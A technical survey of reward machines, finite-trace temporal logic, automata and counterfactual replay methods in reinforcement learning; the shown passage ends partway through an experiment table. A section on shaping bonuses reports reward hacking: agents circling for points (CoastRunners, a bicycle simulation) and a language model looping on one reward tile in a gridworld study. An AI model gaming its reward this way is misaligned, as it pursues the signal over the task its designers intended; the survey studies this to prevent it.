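# Temporal-logic task specifications in reinforcement learning: reward machines, automata and causal knowledge

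## Why some rewards need memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the standard theory, the reward depends only on the current step. Many ordinary tasks do not fit that theory, because an instruction such as "fetch the key, then leave, and never enter room 3" concerns a whole sequence of events.

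Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time, with operators such as "eventually", "until" and "always". Designers can use it to specify such tasks exactly. A finite automaton, which moves between a fixed number of states as it reads events, lets a learner track its progress through the task. Researchers have combined logic, automata and reward since the 1990s. More recently, some have added rules about which events in the environment cause or prevent others, hoping to reduce the trial and error the learner needs.

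### The standard model

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state, earlier events affect neither what happens next nor the reward.

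A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

Q-learning is a classic way to find such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, towards what it has just observed:

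Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. To keep discovering things, the agent usually explores ε-greedily: with probability ε it acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. In a small, finite environment Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

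### Coffee first, then the office

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a small office building, laid out as a grid, to illustrate the problem. The agent must deliver coffee to the office without breaking any decorations. It picks up coffee by stepping on one marked square and delivers it by stepping on another, the office. If it steps on a decoration, the decoration breaks.

A corridor of 21 cells, numbered 0 to 20, shows what goes wrong. The coffee machine is in cell 0 and the office is in cell 20. The agent starts in cell 10 and can move left or right, and the state is its cell number. When the agent enters the office after having visited the coffee machine, it should receive a reward of 1 and the episode should end. Entering the office without coffee should give no reward.

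The step from cell 19 to cell 20 should earn a reward of 1 with coffee and 0 without it, yet the state, action and next state are the same in both cases. A reward function that depends only on these three has a single value for r(19, right, 20), so it can't express the task. A reward that depends on the history in this way is called non-Markovian.

The policy has the same problem. A deterministic policy that depends only on the cell number must pick one direction for each cell, but in cell 10 the agent needs to go left before it has coffee and right afterwards. If the policy picks left, the agent never gets past cell 10 to the office, and if it picks right, the agent never reaches the coffee. A policy that picks a direction at random in each cell eventually finishes, but only by wandering.

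*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) describes a similar failure in an agent that should bring coffee only on request. If its learning method ignores earlier requests, which affect the reward, the agent may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how costly coffee is to make.

One bit of memory, recording whether the agent has visited the coffee machine, fixes the problem in the corridor. The 21 states become 42 pairs of cell and bit. On those pairs the reward is Markovian again, and the best policy is simply to go left while the bit is 0 and right once it is 1. Gaon and Brafman note that the state can be extended this way in all but pathological cases. So whether a reward is non-Markovian depends on the choice of state. The corridor reward would have been Markovian if the designer had included "is carrying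 coffee" in the state. Finding the right extra variables by hand is easy for one errand, but it gets difficult for a task with a dozen conditions, some about order and some about things that must never happen.

### Propositions, labels and traces

To describe histories systematically, we first have to decide which events count. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about the current step, such as "the agent is at the office". A labelling function L takes a step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of propositions that are true at that step. The corridor has two propositions, *coffee* and *office*, and L returns the empty set for most steps. Theoretical work usually assumes that these labels are correct, but a camera or other sensor on a real robot may get them wrong.

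*Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams* (Paliwal, Roy and colleagues, 2023) combines these pieces in a labelled MDP. Like an ordinary MDP, it has states, an initial state, actions and transition probabilities, but it also has a set of propositions and a labelling function. Its reward function takes the whole history of states and actions as input, rather than a single step.

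An episode in a labelled MDP produces a trace, the sequence of sets of propositions true at each step. In the corridor, the trace of a successful episode is some empty sets, then {coffee}, then more empty sets, then {office}. If the agent visits the places in the wrong order and then runs out of time, {office} comes first. Both traces contain the same events, so only their order distinguishes success from failure. A trace omits everything irrelevant to the task, including the agent's route, so a short formula or a small automaton can often describe a task in an environment with a very large number of states.

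### How rarely chance finishes the job

With the extra bit, the corridor task is an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning will solve it in the limit. Learning may be slow, though, because the only reward comes at the very end. Until the agent has found it once, every estimate stays at zero, and an agent that breaks ties at random chooses its actions at random.

We can calculate the odds exactly for the corridor, assuming that the agent steps left or right with equal probability, turns back at either end, and takes at most 100 steps per episode. The third row of the table adds a return to the coffee machine after the delivery.

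| Task | Shortest route | Chance of success in 100 random steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 steps | about 1 in 3 |
| Coffee, then office | 30 steps | about 1 in 190 |
| Coffee, then office, then back to the machine | 50 steps | about 1 in 670,000 |

So the agent needs around 190 episodes, or nearly 19,000 steps, to get its first reward for an errand that takes 30 steps when done directly. With 500-step episodes, the chance of completing the two-part errand rises to about 40 percent. The numbers also differ in two-dimensional grids with walls, but there too the odds of finishing shrink with each added subgoal when time is short.

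The agent also learns little from its first success. The update rule above changes only the estimate for the last step, from cell 19 into the office with coffee in hand. On later visits, the agent can improve its estimate for cell 18, then cell 17, and so on back to the start.

Experiments with learners that have the right memory show the same difficulty. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) includes a task with three subtasks in sequence, which the learner tracks with an automaton. When the agent also received intermediate rewards for progress, it converged in 75 episodes. Without them, its average rate of satisfying the task over the same number of episodes was 5.67 percent, and it needed many more episodes to reach a similar level. This is only one task and one algorithm, but the comparison shows that exploration can still take many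 episodes even when memory makes the task expressible. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods for adding intermediate rewards, Bahrpeyma (2026) still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

### Bonuses that backfire

Reward shaping, the obvious response, rewards the agent for partial progress, but it can make repeating one step more rewarding than finishing the task. If the designer of the corridor adds a bonus of 0.5 for entering the coffee cell, the agent can keep stepping out and back in, collecting 0.5 every second step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, this gives a discounted return of about 25, compared with about 1.3 for picking up the coffee once and delivering it. Delivery remains the better choice only if the bonus is below roughly 0.017, a threshold that depends on the discount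 factor and the length of the corridor.

Real learners have found such loops. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Getting closer to the goal earned a reward, but moving away from it cost nothing, so the agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race.

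In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed several language models in a small gridworld called Boat Race, where the agent gets reward for passing over arrow tiles and the designer wants it to complete full laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping onto one arrow tile and back off it. Its average observed reward was 9.43, compared with 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, so the loop was a poor strategy even by the reward the model could see. Unlike in CoastRunners, where the reward itself favoured circling, the model settled on the first rewarding behaviour it found and missed a better one, which is closer to the exploration problem of the corridor.

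Repairing the coffee bonus by giving it only on the first visit makes the bonus itself non-Markovian, because whether a visit is the first depends on history. The repaired bonus therefore needs its own memory, and it still doesn't enforce the order of visits. Suppose the designer gives one bonus for the first visit to the coffee machine and an equal one for the first visit to the office. An agent starting in cell 12 is closer to the office, so it does best by going there first and then to the machine. This earns both bonuses without delivering any coffee.

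Intermediate rewards can be added safely if they are based on a potential, a number assigned to each state. The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses it when the potential falls, so going in circles earns nothing extra. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known reward-shaping failures to bonuses that did not come from a potential. Even so, the potential has to be defined on states that contain the relevant history. In one of their test problems, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and they enlarged the state to record the flags collected so far.

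### Rewards written as formulas

The logical alternative is to define the reward on the history and let an algorithm work out what memory is needed. In their 1996 paper *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed attaching rewards to temporal-logic formulas. They worked in planning, where the transition probabilities are known in advance, and called their model a decision process with non-Markovian reward. The designer supplies a finite list of formulas and assigns a reward to each. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the rewards for the formulas that are true of the history so far.

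Their logic looks backwards, on the grounds that an agent should earn rewards for what has actually happened. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for "at the previous step", "at some point so far", "always so far" and "since". Writing once(x) for "x has been true at some point so far", the corridor task becomes

office ∧ once(coffee),

which is true exactly when the agent is at the office and has had coffee.

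Much of the notation's value is that it makes designers distinguish between similar tasks. "Reach goal G", for example, can mean several things. Rewarding the formula G gives the agent a reward at every step where G holds, so it has a reason to stay there. Rewarding "G now, and never before" gives the reward only once. Another formula rewards G at most once every k steps. Similarly, the designer can reward any delivery after a request, only the first one, or only one that arrives within k steps, with a larger reward for a faster response. The repeated coffee bonus above is equivalent to using the first formula when the designer meant the second.

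To recover an ordinary MDP, the algorithm works out what must have been true one step ago for a formula to be true now. The formula once(coffee) is true now if *coffee* is true now or if once(coffee) was already true at the previous step. The second condition supplies the bit of memory needed in the corridor example. The algorithm collects all such conditions, labels each state with the ones that hold, and assigns the reward to the labelled states. Bacchus and colleagues proved that the resulting MDP is equivalent to the original problem, so an optimal policy for one yields an optimal policy for the other.

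Adding memory increases the number of states. In the paper's worked example, the reward requires Q now and P two steps earlier, and four states grow to twelve. In general, the number of states can grow by a factor of up to 2 to the power of the total length of the formulas. Sometimes exponential growth is unavoidable. Rewarding the agent whenever P was true exactly n steps ago requires remembering whether P held at each of the last n steps, which makes 2ⁿ possible memories. The paper argues that such growth occurs mostly when the task requires a lot of history, and supports this with examples and proofs but no experiments. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), a follow-up by the same three researchers, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, turned to more compact ways of solving these problems.

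Gaon and Brafman point out that these early translations ran offline, with complete knowledge of the model and the reward, which a reinforcement learner does not have. They trace the move to reinforcement learning to proposals such as Michael Littman's, for robots whose rewards come from a designer rather than the world, and to later work that used temporal logics over finite traces. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that an agent may have to discover the transition probabilities, but somebody had to program the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner. They represent this structure with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes in the true propositions at each step and determines the reward.

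## Writing a task as a formula and turning it into an automaton

A designer can draw a reward machine by hand, but for tasks with more than a couple of steps, it is often easier to write a formula and have a program build the machine from it. Much of the work in this area uses linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf). The original logic, LTL, comes from computer science, where it is used to specify programs that may run forever, so its formulas describe infinite traces. LTLf applies the same notation to traces that end, which suits a learner that works in episodes.

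### The operators

De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build formulas from propositions using "not", "and" and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"):

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

The remaining operators are shorthand. "Eventually φ", written F φ, stands for true U φ, and "always φ", written G φ, stands for ¬F ¬φ. Whether a formula is true depends on the step where we start reading the trace, so the table gives the condition for an arbitrary step i. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step.

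| Formula | True at step i if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | step i + 1 exists and φ is true there | X office: at the office one step from now |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 | ¬plant U office: reach the office without touching the plant on the way |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at step i or some later step | F coffee: get coffee sooner or later |
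| G φ (always) | φ is true at every step from i to the end | G ¬plant: never touch the plant |
| N φ (weak next) | step i is the last one, or φ is true at step i + 1 | N ¬plant: no plant at the next step, if there is one |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is | ¬office W coffee: no office before coffee, even if coffee never comes |

At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, so "not next φ" is true there and "next not φ" is false. Over infinite traces, G F coffee requires the agent to keep coming back for coffee forever. Over finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it requires only that *coffee* be true at the last step, and F G coffee requires the same. A designer who copies a patrolling task written for infinite traces into LTLf therefore rewards the agent for where it stops. Formulas such as G(request → F coffee), "every request is followed by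 coffee", keep a useful meaning over finite traces.

### One task, written three ways

Take the task "get coffee, then reach the office, never touch the plant". In LTLf it becomes

F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬plant.

The first half requires a step with coffee and a later step at the office. Without the X, a single step with both labels would count as getting the coffee and delivering it. The X makes no difference in a grid where the coffee and the office are in different cells, but it might on another map.

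To turn the formula into an automaton, we work out what the rest of the trace must still satisfy after each step. At the start, that is the whole formula, and a step with no labels leaves it unchanged. After a step with coffee, F office ∧ G ¬plant remains. After the office, only G ¬plant remains. Touching the plant at any point leaves "false", which no continuation can satisfy. These four remainders are the states of the automaton. If the trace ends when only G ¬plant remains, the formula is satisfied, so that state is accepting and the other three are not.

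The result is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has a finite set of states V, an initial state, a set of accepting states, an alphabet and a transition function δ. The alphabet here is 2ᴾ, which contains every possible set of true propositions. For each state and each such set, δ gives exactly one next state. The DFA accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole trace. The last column of the table is for the reward machine for the same task.

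| State | Labels at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: no coffee yet | plant | q₃ | 0 |
| q₀ | coffee, no plant | q₁ | 0 |
| q₀ | neither coffee nor plant | q₀ | 0 |
| q₁: has coffee | plant | q₃ | 0 |
| q₁ | office, no plant | q₂ | 1 |
| q₁ | neither office nor plant | q₁ | 0 |
| q₂: delivered (accepting) | plant | q₃ | episode over |
| q₂ | no plant | q₂ | episode over |
| q₃: touched the plant | anything | q₃ | episode over |

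Suppose an episode produces the trace ∅, {coffee}, ∅, {office}. The DFA starts in q₀, moves to q₀, q₁, q₁ and q₂ in turn, and accepts. The reward machine passes through the same states and outputs the rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1.

In the sequence {office}, {coffee}, {plant}, {office}, the first visit to the office changes nothing because the agent has no coffee. The coffee moves the DFA to q₁, and the plant moves it to q₃, where it stays through the last step, so it rejects the sequence. The reward machine outputs 0 three times and ends the episode at the plant, so the second visit to the office never happens.

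### Reward machines and plain acceptance

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine over a set P of propositions as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the initial state. T is a set of terminal states, separate from U, that end the episode. Their name for this set is F, but F already means "eventually" here. The function δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ T gives the next state, and δᵣ gives the reward. In the coffee task, U contains q₀ and q₁, and T contains q₂ and q₃.

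The definition has a general version and a simple one. In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a reward function over (s, a, s′), so the reward within one stage of a task can depend on details of the environment. In the simple version, δᵣ: U × 2ᴾ → ℝ returns a number for each machine state and set of labels. The coffee machine and most other machines in this literature use the simple version.

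A DFA accepts or rejects a trace only when the trace ends. In the task DFAs of Paliwal and colleagues, an episode earns a positive reward if and only if the DFA accepts its trace. A reward machine outputs a number at every step, so it can give different rewards for different outcomes and reward partial progress. One task in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching three places in the right order. A reward machine's terminal states also differ from a DFA's accepting states because they can mark failure as well as success.

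Converting a verdict into rewards takes some care. In the DFA above, q₂ is accepting but the agent can still leave it, by delivering the coffee and then bumping into the plant. If the machine gave its reward on entering q₂ and let the episode run on, the agent would keep a reward for a trace that violates the formula. Ending the episode on delivery removes the problem. Otherwise the designer has to decide whether the ban on touching the plant lasts beyond the delivery. If it doesn't, the formula should be

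¬plant U (coffee ∧ ¬plant ∧ X(¬plant U (office ∧ ¬plant))),

which makes q₂ permanent.

### How large the automaton gets

In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015), De Giacomo and Vardi translate a formula in two steps. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. Each state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. At a step with coffee, for instance, the automaton can either move to a state that requires only the office, or stay in one that requires a later coffee and then the office. The second step makes the automaton deterministic by tracking the set of states it could be in.

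Each step can cause exponential growth, so in the worst case the size of the DFA is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives the same bounds.

Two examples show where the growth comes from. Visiting ten rooms in a fixed order takes 11 states, one for each number of rooms visited so far. Visiting them in any order takes 1,024 states, because the automaton has to record which rooms remain, even though the formula, F room₁ ∧ … ∧ F room₁₀, is no harder to write. The second example is a condition on what happened a fixed number of steps ago, which also made the formulas of Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove grow exponentially. For "coffee exactly 20 steps before the end", a nondeterministic automaton needs 22 states, since it can guess which coffee comes 20 steps before the end, but the smallest DFA has 2²¹, more than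 two million.

*DeepDFA* (2026) reports that the automata are often quite small in practice and that translation tools scale well. This is plausible for tasks with a few ordered subgoals, which most experiments use, but less so for tasks with many unordered subgoals. A large automaton makes learning harder as well as translation, since one with 1,024 states could multiply the number of states in the environment by about a thousand.

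### What finite automata can't express

Finite automata recognise exactly the regular languages, the sets of traces that a regular expression can describe. LTLf can express only some of these. For example, a two-state automaton can represent the task of pressing a lamp's toggle button an odd number of times by switching state at each press, but no LTLf formula over the button presses can express it. De Giacomo and Vardi give similar examples, such as traces of even length, and propose a richer logic, LDLf, that allows regular expressions inside the temporal operators. LDLf is as expressive as finite automata, and checking whether a formula is satisfiable is in the same complexity class as for LTLf.

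One argument for writing tasks in LTLf rather than as regular expressions is that regular expressions are too low-level and lack direct ways to write "and" and "not". Adding "never touch the plant" to an LTLf task takes one conjunction, whereas in a regular expression it means rewriting every part. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that a reward machine can represent anything written in LTLf or as a regular expression, so tasks in either form can be translated into one. Reward machines can't state conditions on an entire infinite trace, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites as an advantage of full LTL.

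Reward machines also cannot count without a limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid in which one cell shows the letter A for the first N visits and then turns into B, where N is random. The agent has to see A N times, then B, then visit a C cell exactly N times. A reward machine with five states cannot give each of the six counts from zero to five As its own state, so at least two counts lead to the same state. From there the machine behaves the same way after both, and it will accept the wrong number of Cs for at least one of them. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

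If N never exceeds 10, about twenty states are enough. Real episodes have a time limit, so N is always bounded in practice. The objection is then that the machine grows with the bound, and somebody has to build a new one whenever the bound changes.

### Adding a counter or a stack

Bester and colleagues add counters to the reward machine. For the letter task, they need only two non-terminal states and one counter. Each A adds one, B moves the machine to its second state, each C subtracts one, and when the counter reaches zero the machine outputs a reward of 1. The machine can test whether a counter is zero but can't otherwise read its value. An ordinary reward machine is the special case that never changes its counters. With two counters, the machine can simulate any computer program.

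Counters help the designer more than the agent, which has to take their values into account when it chooses actions. Bester and colleagues bound each value by the length of the episode times the largest increment. The task description stays short however large N is, but the number of situations the agent must learn about still grows with the bound.

A stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can change only at the top. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and then return to the exit by the path it came. On the way in, the machine puts each direction of travel on the stack. On the way back, each move must be the opposite of the direction on top, which the machine then removes. A single counter isn't enough, because the order of the moves matters as well as their number.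 Two counters are enough in principle, but they must encode the whole path as numbers. The paper describes a related language, made up of words followed by their own reversal, for which the number of counter values must grow exponentially with the length of the word.

The number of cases also explodes if the policy depends on the entire stack. With four directions and up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. If the policy sees only the top symbol, there are five possibilities, counting the empty stack. The top symbol is enough in the maze because it determines the next move back. Varricchione and colleagues also give a test for whether the top k symbols are enough on other tasks. However, the test requires first solving the problem with the full stack, so it takes the most computation on the tasks where using only the top k symbols would save the most.

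### Quantifiers and chance

The ten-room problem arises instead because ordinary reward machines name every object separately, so they can't express "all the yellow ones". *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels transitions with first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". Its running example is "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal". An ordinary machine needs states for the different subsets of yellow checkpoints visited and a separate condition for each blue one. The first-order machine needs only one "for all" transition for the yellow checkpoints and one "there exists" transition for the blue ones. It also works unchanged on a map with more checkpoints.

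Ardon and colleagues move this memory into the agent's observations, adding one bit per yellow checkpoint to make the stage Markovian again. Six checkpoints therefore still give 64 combinations, but these are now outside the machine.

The benefit of first-order machines is clearer when a program has to infer the machine from experience. On "visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal", with two yellow checkpoints, both methods found the correct machine, and the first-order version led to faster learning. On a task that allowed any green checkpoint except one and forbade stepping on lava, the two performed about equally. On the longest task, only the first-order method found the correct machine. The ordinary machine needed two more states and twice as many transitions, and the search for it timed out. All of these tests used one small grid.

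Probabilistic reward machines represent tasks whose outcome is partly random. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2024), in *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment*, credit the idea to Velasquez and colleagues. The function τ(u, ℓ, u′) gives the probability that the machine moves from state u to u′ when it reads the set of labels ℓ, and σ(u, ℓ, u′) gives the reward for that transition. If every probability is 0 or 1, the machine is an ordinary reward machine.

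In their example, an agent in a 5-by-5 grid can bring either coffee or soda to the office. Delivering soda always earns a reward of 1. The coffee machine produces bad coffee 10 percent of the time, and delivering bad coffee earns only 0.1 instead of 1, so a coffee delivery earns 0.91 on average before discounting. The labels are the same for good and bad coffee, so no deterministic machine that reads only these labels can always output the right reward. The probabilistic machine moves at random to a "good coffee" or a "bad coffee" state when the agent picks up the coffee, and the reward on delivery depends on that state.

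### Guards instead of labels

All the machines described so far need a labelling function that somebody has to write, and most standard reinforcement-learning environments don't come with one. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machine removes this need by reading the environment's state directly. Each transition has a guard, which is a formula over the state's variables. The guard for an office might be 5 ≤ x < 6 ∧ 5 ≤ y < 6.

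Formally, the machine is a tuple (L, Q, q₀, δ, σ): a logic L for writing guards, a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a set δ of transitions with their guards, and a function σ that gives the reward for a machine state and a guard. Guards leading from one machine state to different successors may never be true together, and every environment state must satisfy some guard. The experiments use linear arithmetic, so guards compare weighted sums of variables with constants. (Zhou and Li had used the same name in 2022 for machines whose guards can refer to the whole trajectory.)

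Krug and Neider tested the idea on three tasks. Two take place in a 15 by 11 office world, with both a grid and a continuous version. In the first, the agent visits two inner offices and returns to the start, for the rewards of 1, 2 and 10 mentioned above. In the second, it visits three corners in order. The third task modifies Mountain Car, a standard control benchmark. The car must climb the right-hand mountain, return to the valley and almost stop, and then climb the left-hand mountain. At regular intervals, they ran the current policy 20 times without exploration, averaged the last ten such scores, and scaled the result so that the maximum is 1.

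When the learner received the machine in advance, it reached a score of 1 in the grid version. In the continuous environments, where a neural network estimated the values, it did well but not optimally. Ordinary reward machines with labels gave identical results in both versions of the office world. Krug and Neider had predicted this, because replacing each guard with a label that is true in the same places turns one method into the other. The comparison therefore confirms that guards work as well as labels, but gives no reason to expect them to speed up learning. Ordinary Q-learning and a neural-network version that saw the last 100 states, both without a machine, did worse.

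In further experiments the learner also had to infer the machine from the rewards it received, either choosing guards from a supplied list or working out the bounds of a rectangular box. Scores were again optimal in the grid and good in the continuous environments. For the task with the inner offices, three of the four inferred machines gave the correct reward on every trace that could occur. The fourth, from the continuous world with inferred boxes, had some edges off by up to about 0.002 of a cell's width.

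The designer still chooses the shape of the guards and, in these experiments, how many each machine state may have. Boxes suit these tasks because the state consists of a few numbers, such as position and speed. If the state is a camera image, no simple inequality over pixels picks out "at the office", so the agent needs a detector. Li and colleagues train one on a fixed set of trajectories with known labels, then use its output to run any reward machine over the same propositions. They test this in an image-based gridworld and on a simulated robot.

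## Learning with the environment and the automaton together

A task automaton helps the agent only if the agent takes the automaton's current state into account when choosing actions. The standard way to do this is to run the automaton alongside the environment and treat each pair of environment state and automaton state as a single state. The combined model is called the product MDP.

### The product MDP

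With a reward machine as the automaton, one step of the product works like this:

1. The environment is in state s and the machine in state u. The agent chooses an action a based on both.
2. The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), exactly as it would without the machine.
3. The labelling function returns the labels L(s, a, s′).
4. The machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) and outputs the reward δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

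So the probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ is the machine state from step 4, and 0 otherwise.

The reward is Markovian in the product because earlier events can affect it only through u, which is now part of the state. The 42 pairs of cell and memory bit in the coffee corridor were a small product of this kind. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy for the product earns the same expected return in the original task, so an algorithm that finds optimal policies for ordinary MDPs also finds one for the original task.

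Adding the machine state makes the Q-table larger. On an open 5-by-5 grid with the task "coffee, then mail, then office", the machine has three non-terminal states: nothing yet, has coffee, and has both. That makes 25 × 3 = 75 pairs of square and machine state. With four possible moves, Q-learning has to estimate 300 values instead of 100. Three of the pairs never occur if the agent starts on an empty square. For example, the agent can't be on the coffee square while the machine is in the "nothing yet" state, because stepping there changes the state. The program can update the machine state u after every step instead of building all the pairs in advance, but the agent still has to learn what to do in each pair it meets.

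### Replaying a step in every machine state

Plain Q-learning on the product updates one value per step:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ].

This ignores something the learner already knows. The designer has supplied the whole machine, so the learner can work out what reward and next machine state the same step would have produced from any other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step from s to s′, the learner goes through every non-terminal machine state ū, computes

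ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)) and r̄ = δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)),

and applies the update to Q(s, ū, a), with r̄ as the reward and (s′, ū′) as the next pair. If ū′ is terminal, the update uses r̄ alone.

When the agent in the corridor enters the office without coffee, plain Q-learning records only that the step earned no reward. CRM also replays the step as if the agent had coffee, which gives a reward of 1, so the agent learns how to complete the delivery before it has ever picked up coffee. An agent moving at random reaches the office in about a third of 100-step episodes, far more often than it delivers coffee.

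An earlier version of the idea, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate function qᵤ for each machine state and updates all of them after every step:

qᵤ(s, a) ← qᵤ(s, a) + α [ δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) + γ max q_u′(s′, a′) − qᵤ(s, a) ], where u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

When the values are stored in a table, QRM and CRM make identical updates. They differ when neural networks estimate the values, because QRM trains one network per machine state and CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, CRM needed a network with 1,024 units per layer to match a set of QRM networks with 64 units per layer. However, CRM is much easier to add to existing algorithms.

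In the tabular case, QRM, CRM and plain Q-learning on the product all converge to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of environment and machine states. CRM converges because the environment's move from s to s′ has the same probability whatever state the machine is in, so a replayed step is as good a sample as a real one. This requires s to include everything that affects the move. If a robot drives more slowly with a full cup, and s doesn't record whether it is carrying one, then replaying an empty-handed step as a coffee-carrying step gives the learner a false sample. Wrong labels would also corrupt the replays.

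The word "counterfactual" can mislead here because CRM doesn't use it in the causal sense. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines counterfactuals using a structural causal model, which specifies how observed and unobserved factors determine each variable's value. One of its examples is the reward an agent would get from one action, given that it was inclined to take another, when a hidden factor affects the reward. CRM doesn't need such a model. It keeps the environment's step exactly as it happened and changes only the machine state, so it can't predict anything about the environment. *Do It for HER* (2026) calls these replays "fake" experience.

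*Do It for HER* later combined the trick with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the agent had been aiming for the place it reached. The learner copies each trajectory once per automaton state and then adds a relabelled version of each copy, giving two artificial trajectories per state. *About Time* (2025) also extends the trick. It adds clocks to reward machines, for tasks with timing constraints, and replays steps with different clock values. In two small benchmark worlds, Taxi and Frozen Lake, this gave significantly higher returns and shorter episodes.

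### Splitting the task into pieces

Toro Icarte and colleagues' third method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), learns a separate policy, called an option, for each transition between two machine states. If the agent must get coffee and mail, in either order, before going to the office, there are five options: getting coffee first, getting mail first, getting coffee after mail, getting mail after coffee, and going to the office. A higher-level policy decides which option to follow next.

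The option for moving from u to v earns the machine's own reward, plus a bonus r⁺ if the machine moves to v, or a penalty r⁻ if it moves to some other state. After each step, its estimate q_{u,v}(s, a) moves towards

r_{u,v} + γ max q_{u,v}(s′, a′),

where r_{u,v} is that combined reward. The second term disappears when the machine leaves u, because the option's job is then over. As in CRM, one real step updates every option. When an option ends after k steps, the higher-level estimate Q(s, u, v) moves towards

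r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ max Q(s′, u′, v′),

where the r's are the machine's rewards along the way.

HRM often learns quickly because each option has a nearby goal. It doesn't always converge to an optimal policy, though, as a corridor with two coffee machines (C), an office (O) and an agent (A) shows:

```
cell   0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
       C   .   .   A   .   .   .   C   .   .   O
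```

The best plan is to go right, pick up coffee in cell 7 and continue to the office, which takes 7 steps. But the left-hand machine is 3 steps away and the right-hand one is 4, so the coffee option learns to go left, where it earns its bonus sooner, and the whole errand takes 13 steps. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the value of the delivery at the start from about 0.53 to about 0.28. More training doesn't help, because the higher-level policy can choose "get coffee" but not which machine to get it from. CRM avoids the problem because the value of having coffee in cell 7 includes the short walk to the office.

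### The original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in four environments. The baseline in each was the same kind of learner running on the product without replays or options. The Double DQN and DDPG learners in the table estimate values with neural networks, and DDPG also handles continuous actions. The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with six joints to control.

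| Environment and learner | Tasks and runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid, Q-learning | 4 delivery and patrol tasks; 60 runs | CRM quickly reached optimal policies; HRM was faster at first but settled for worse ones; both beat the baseline |
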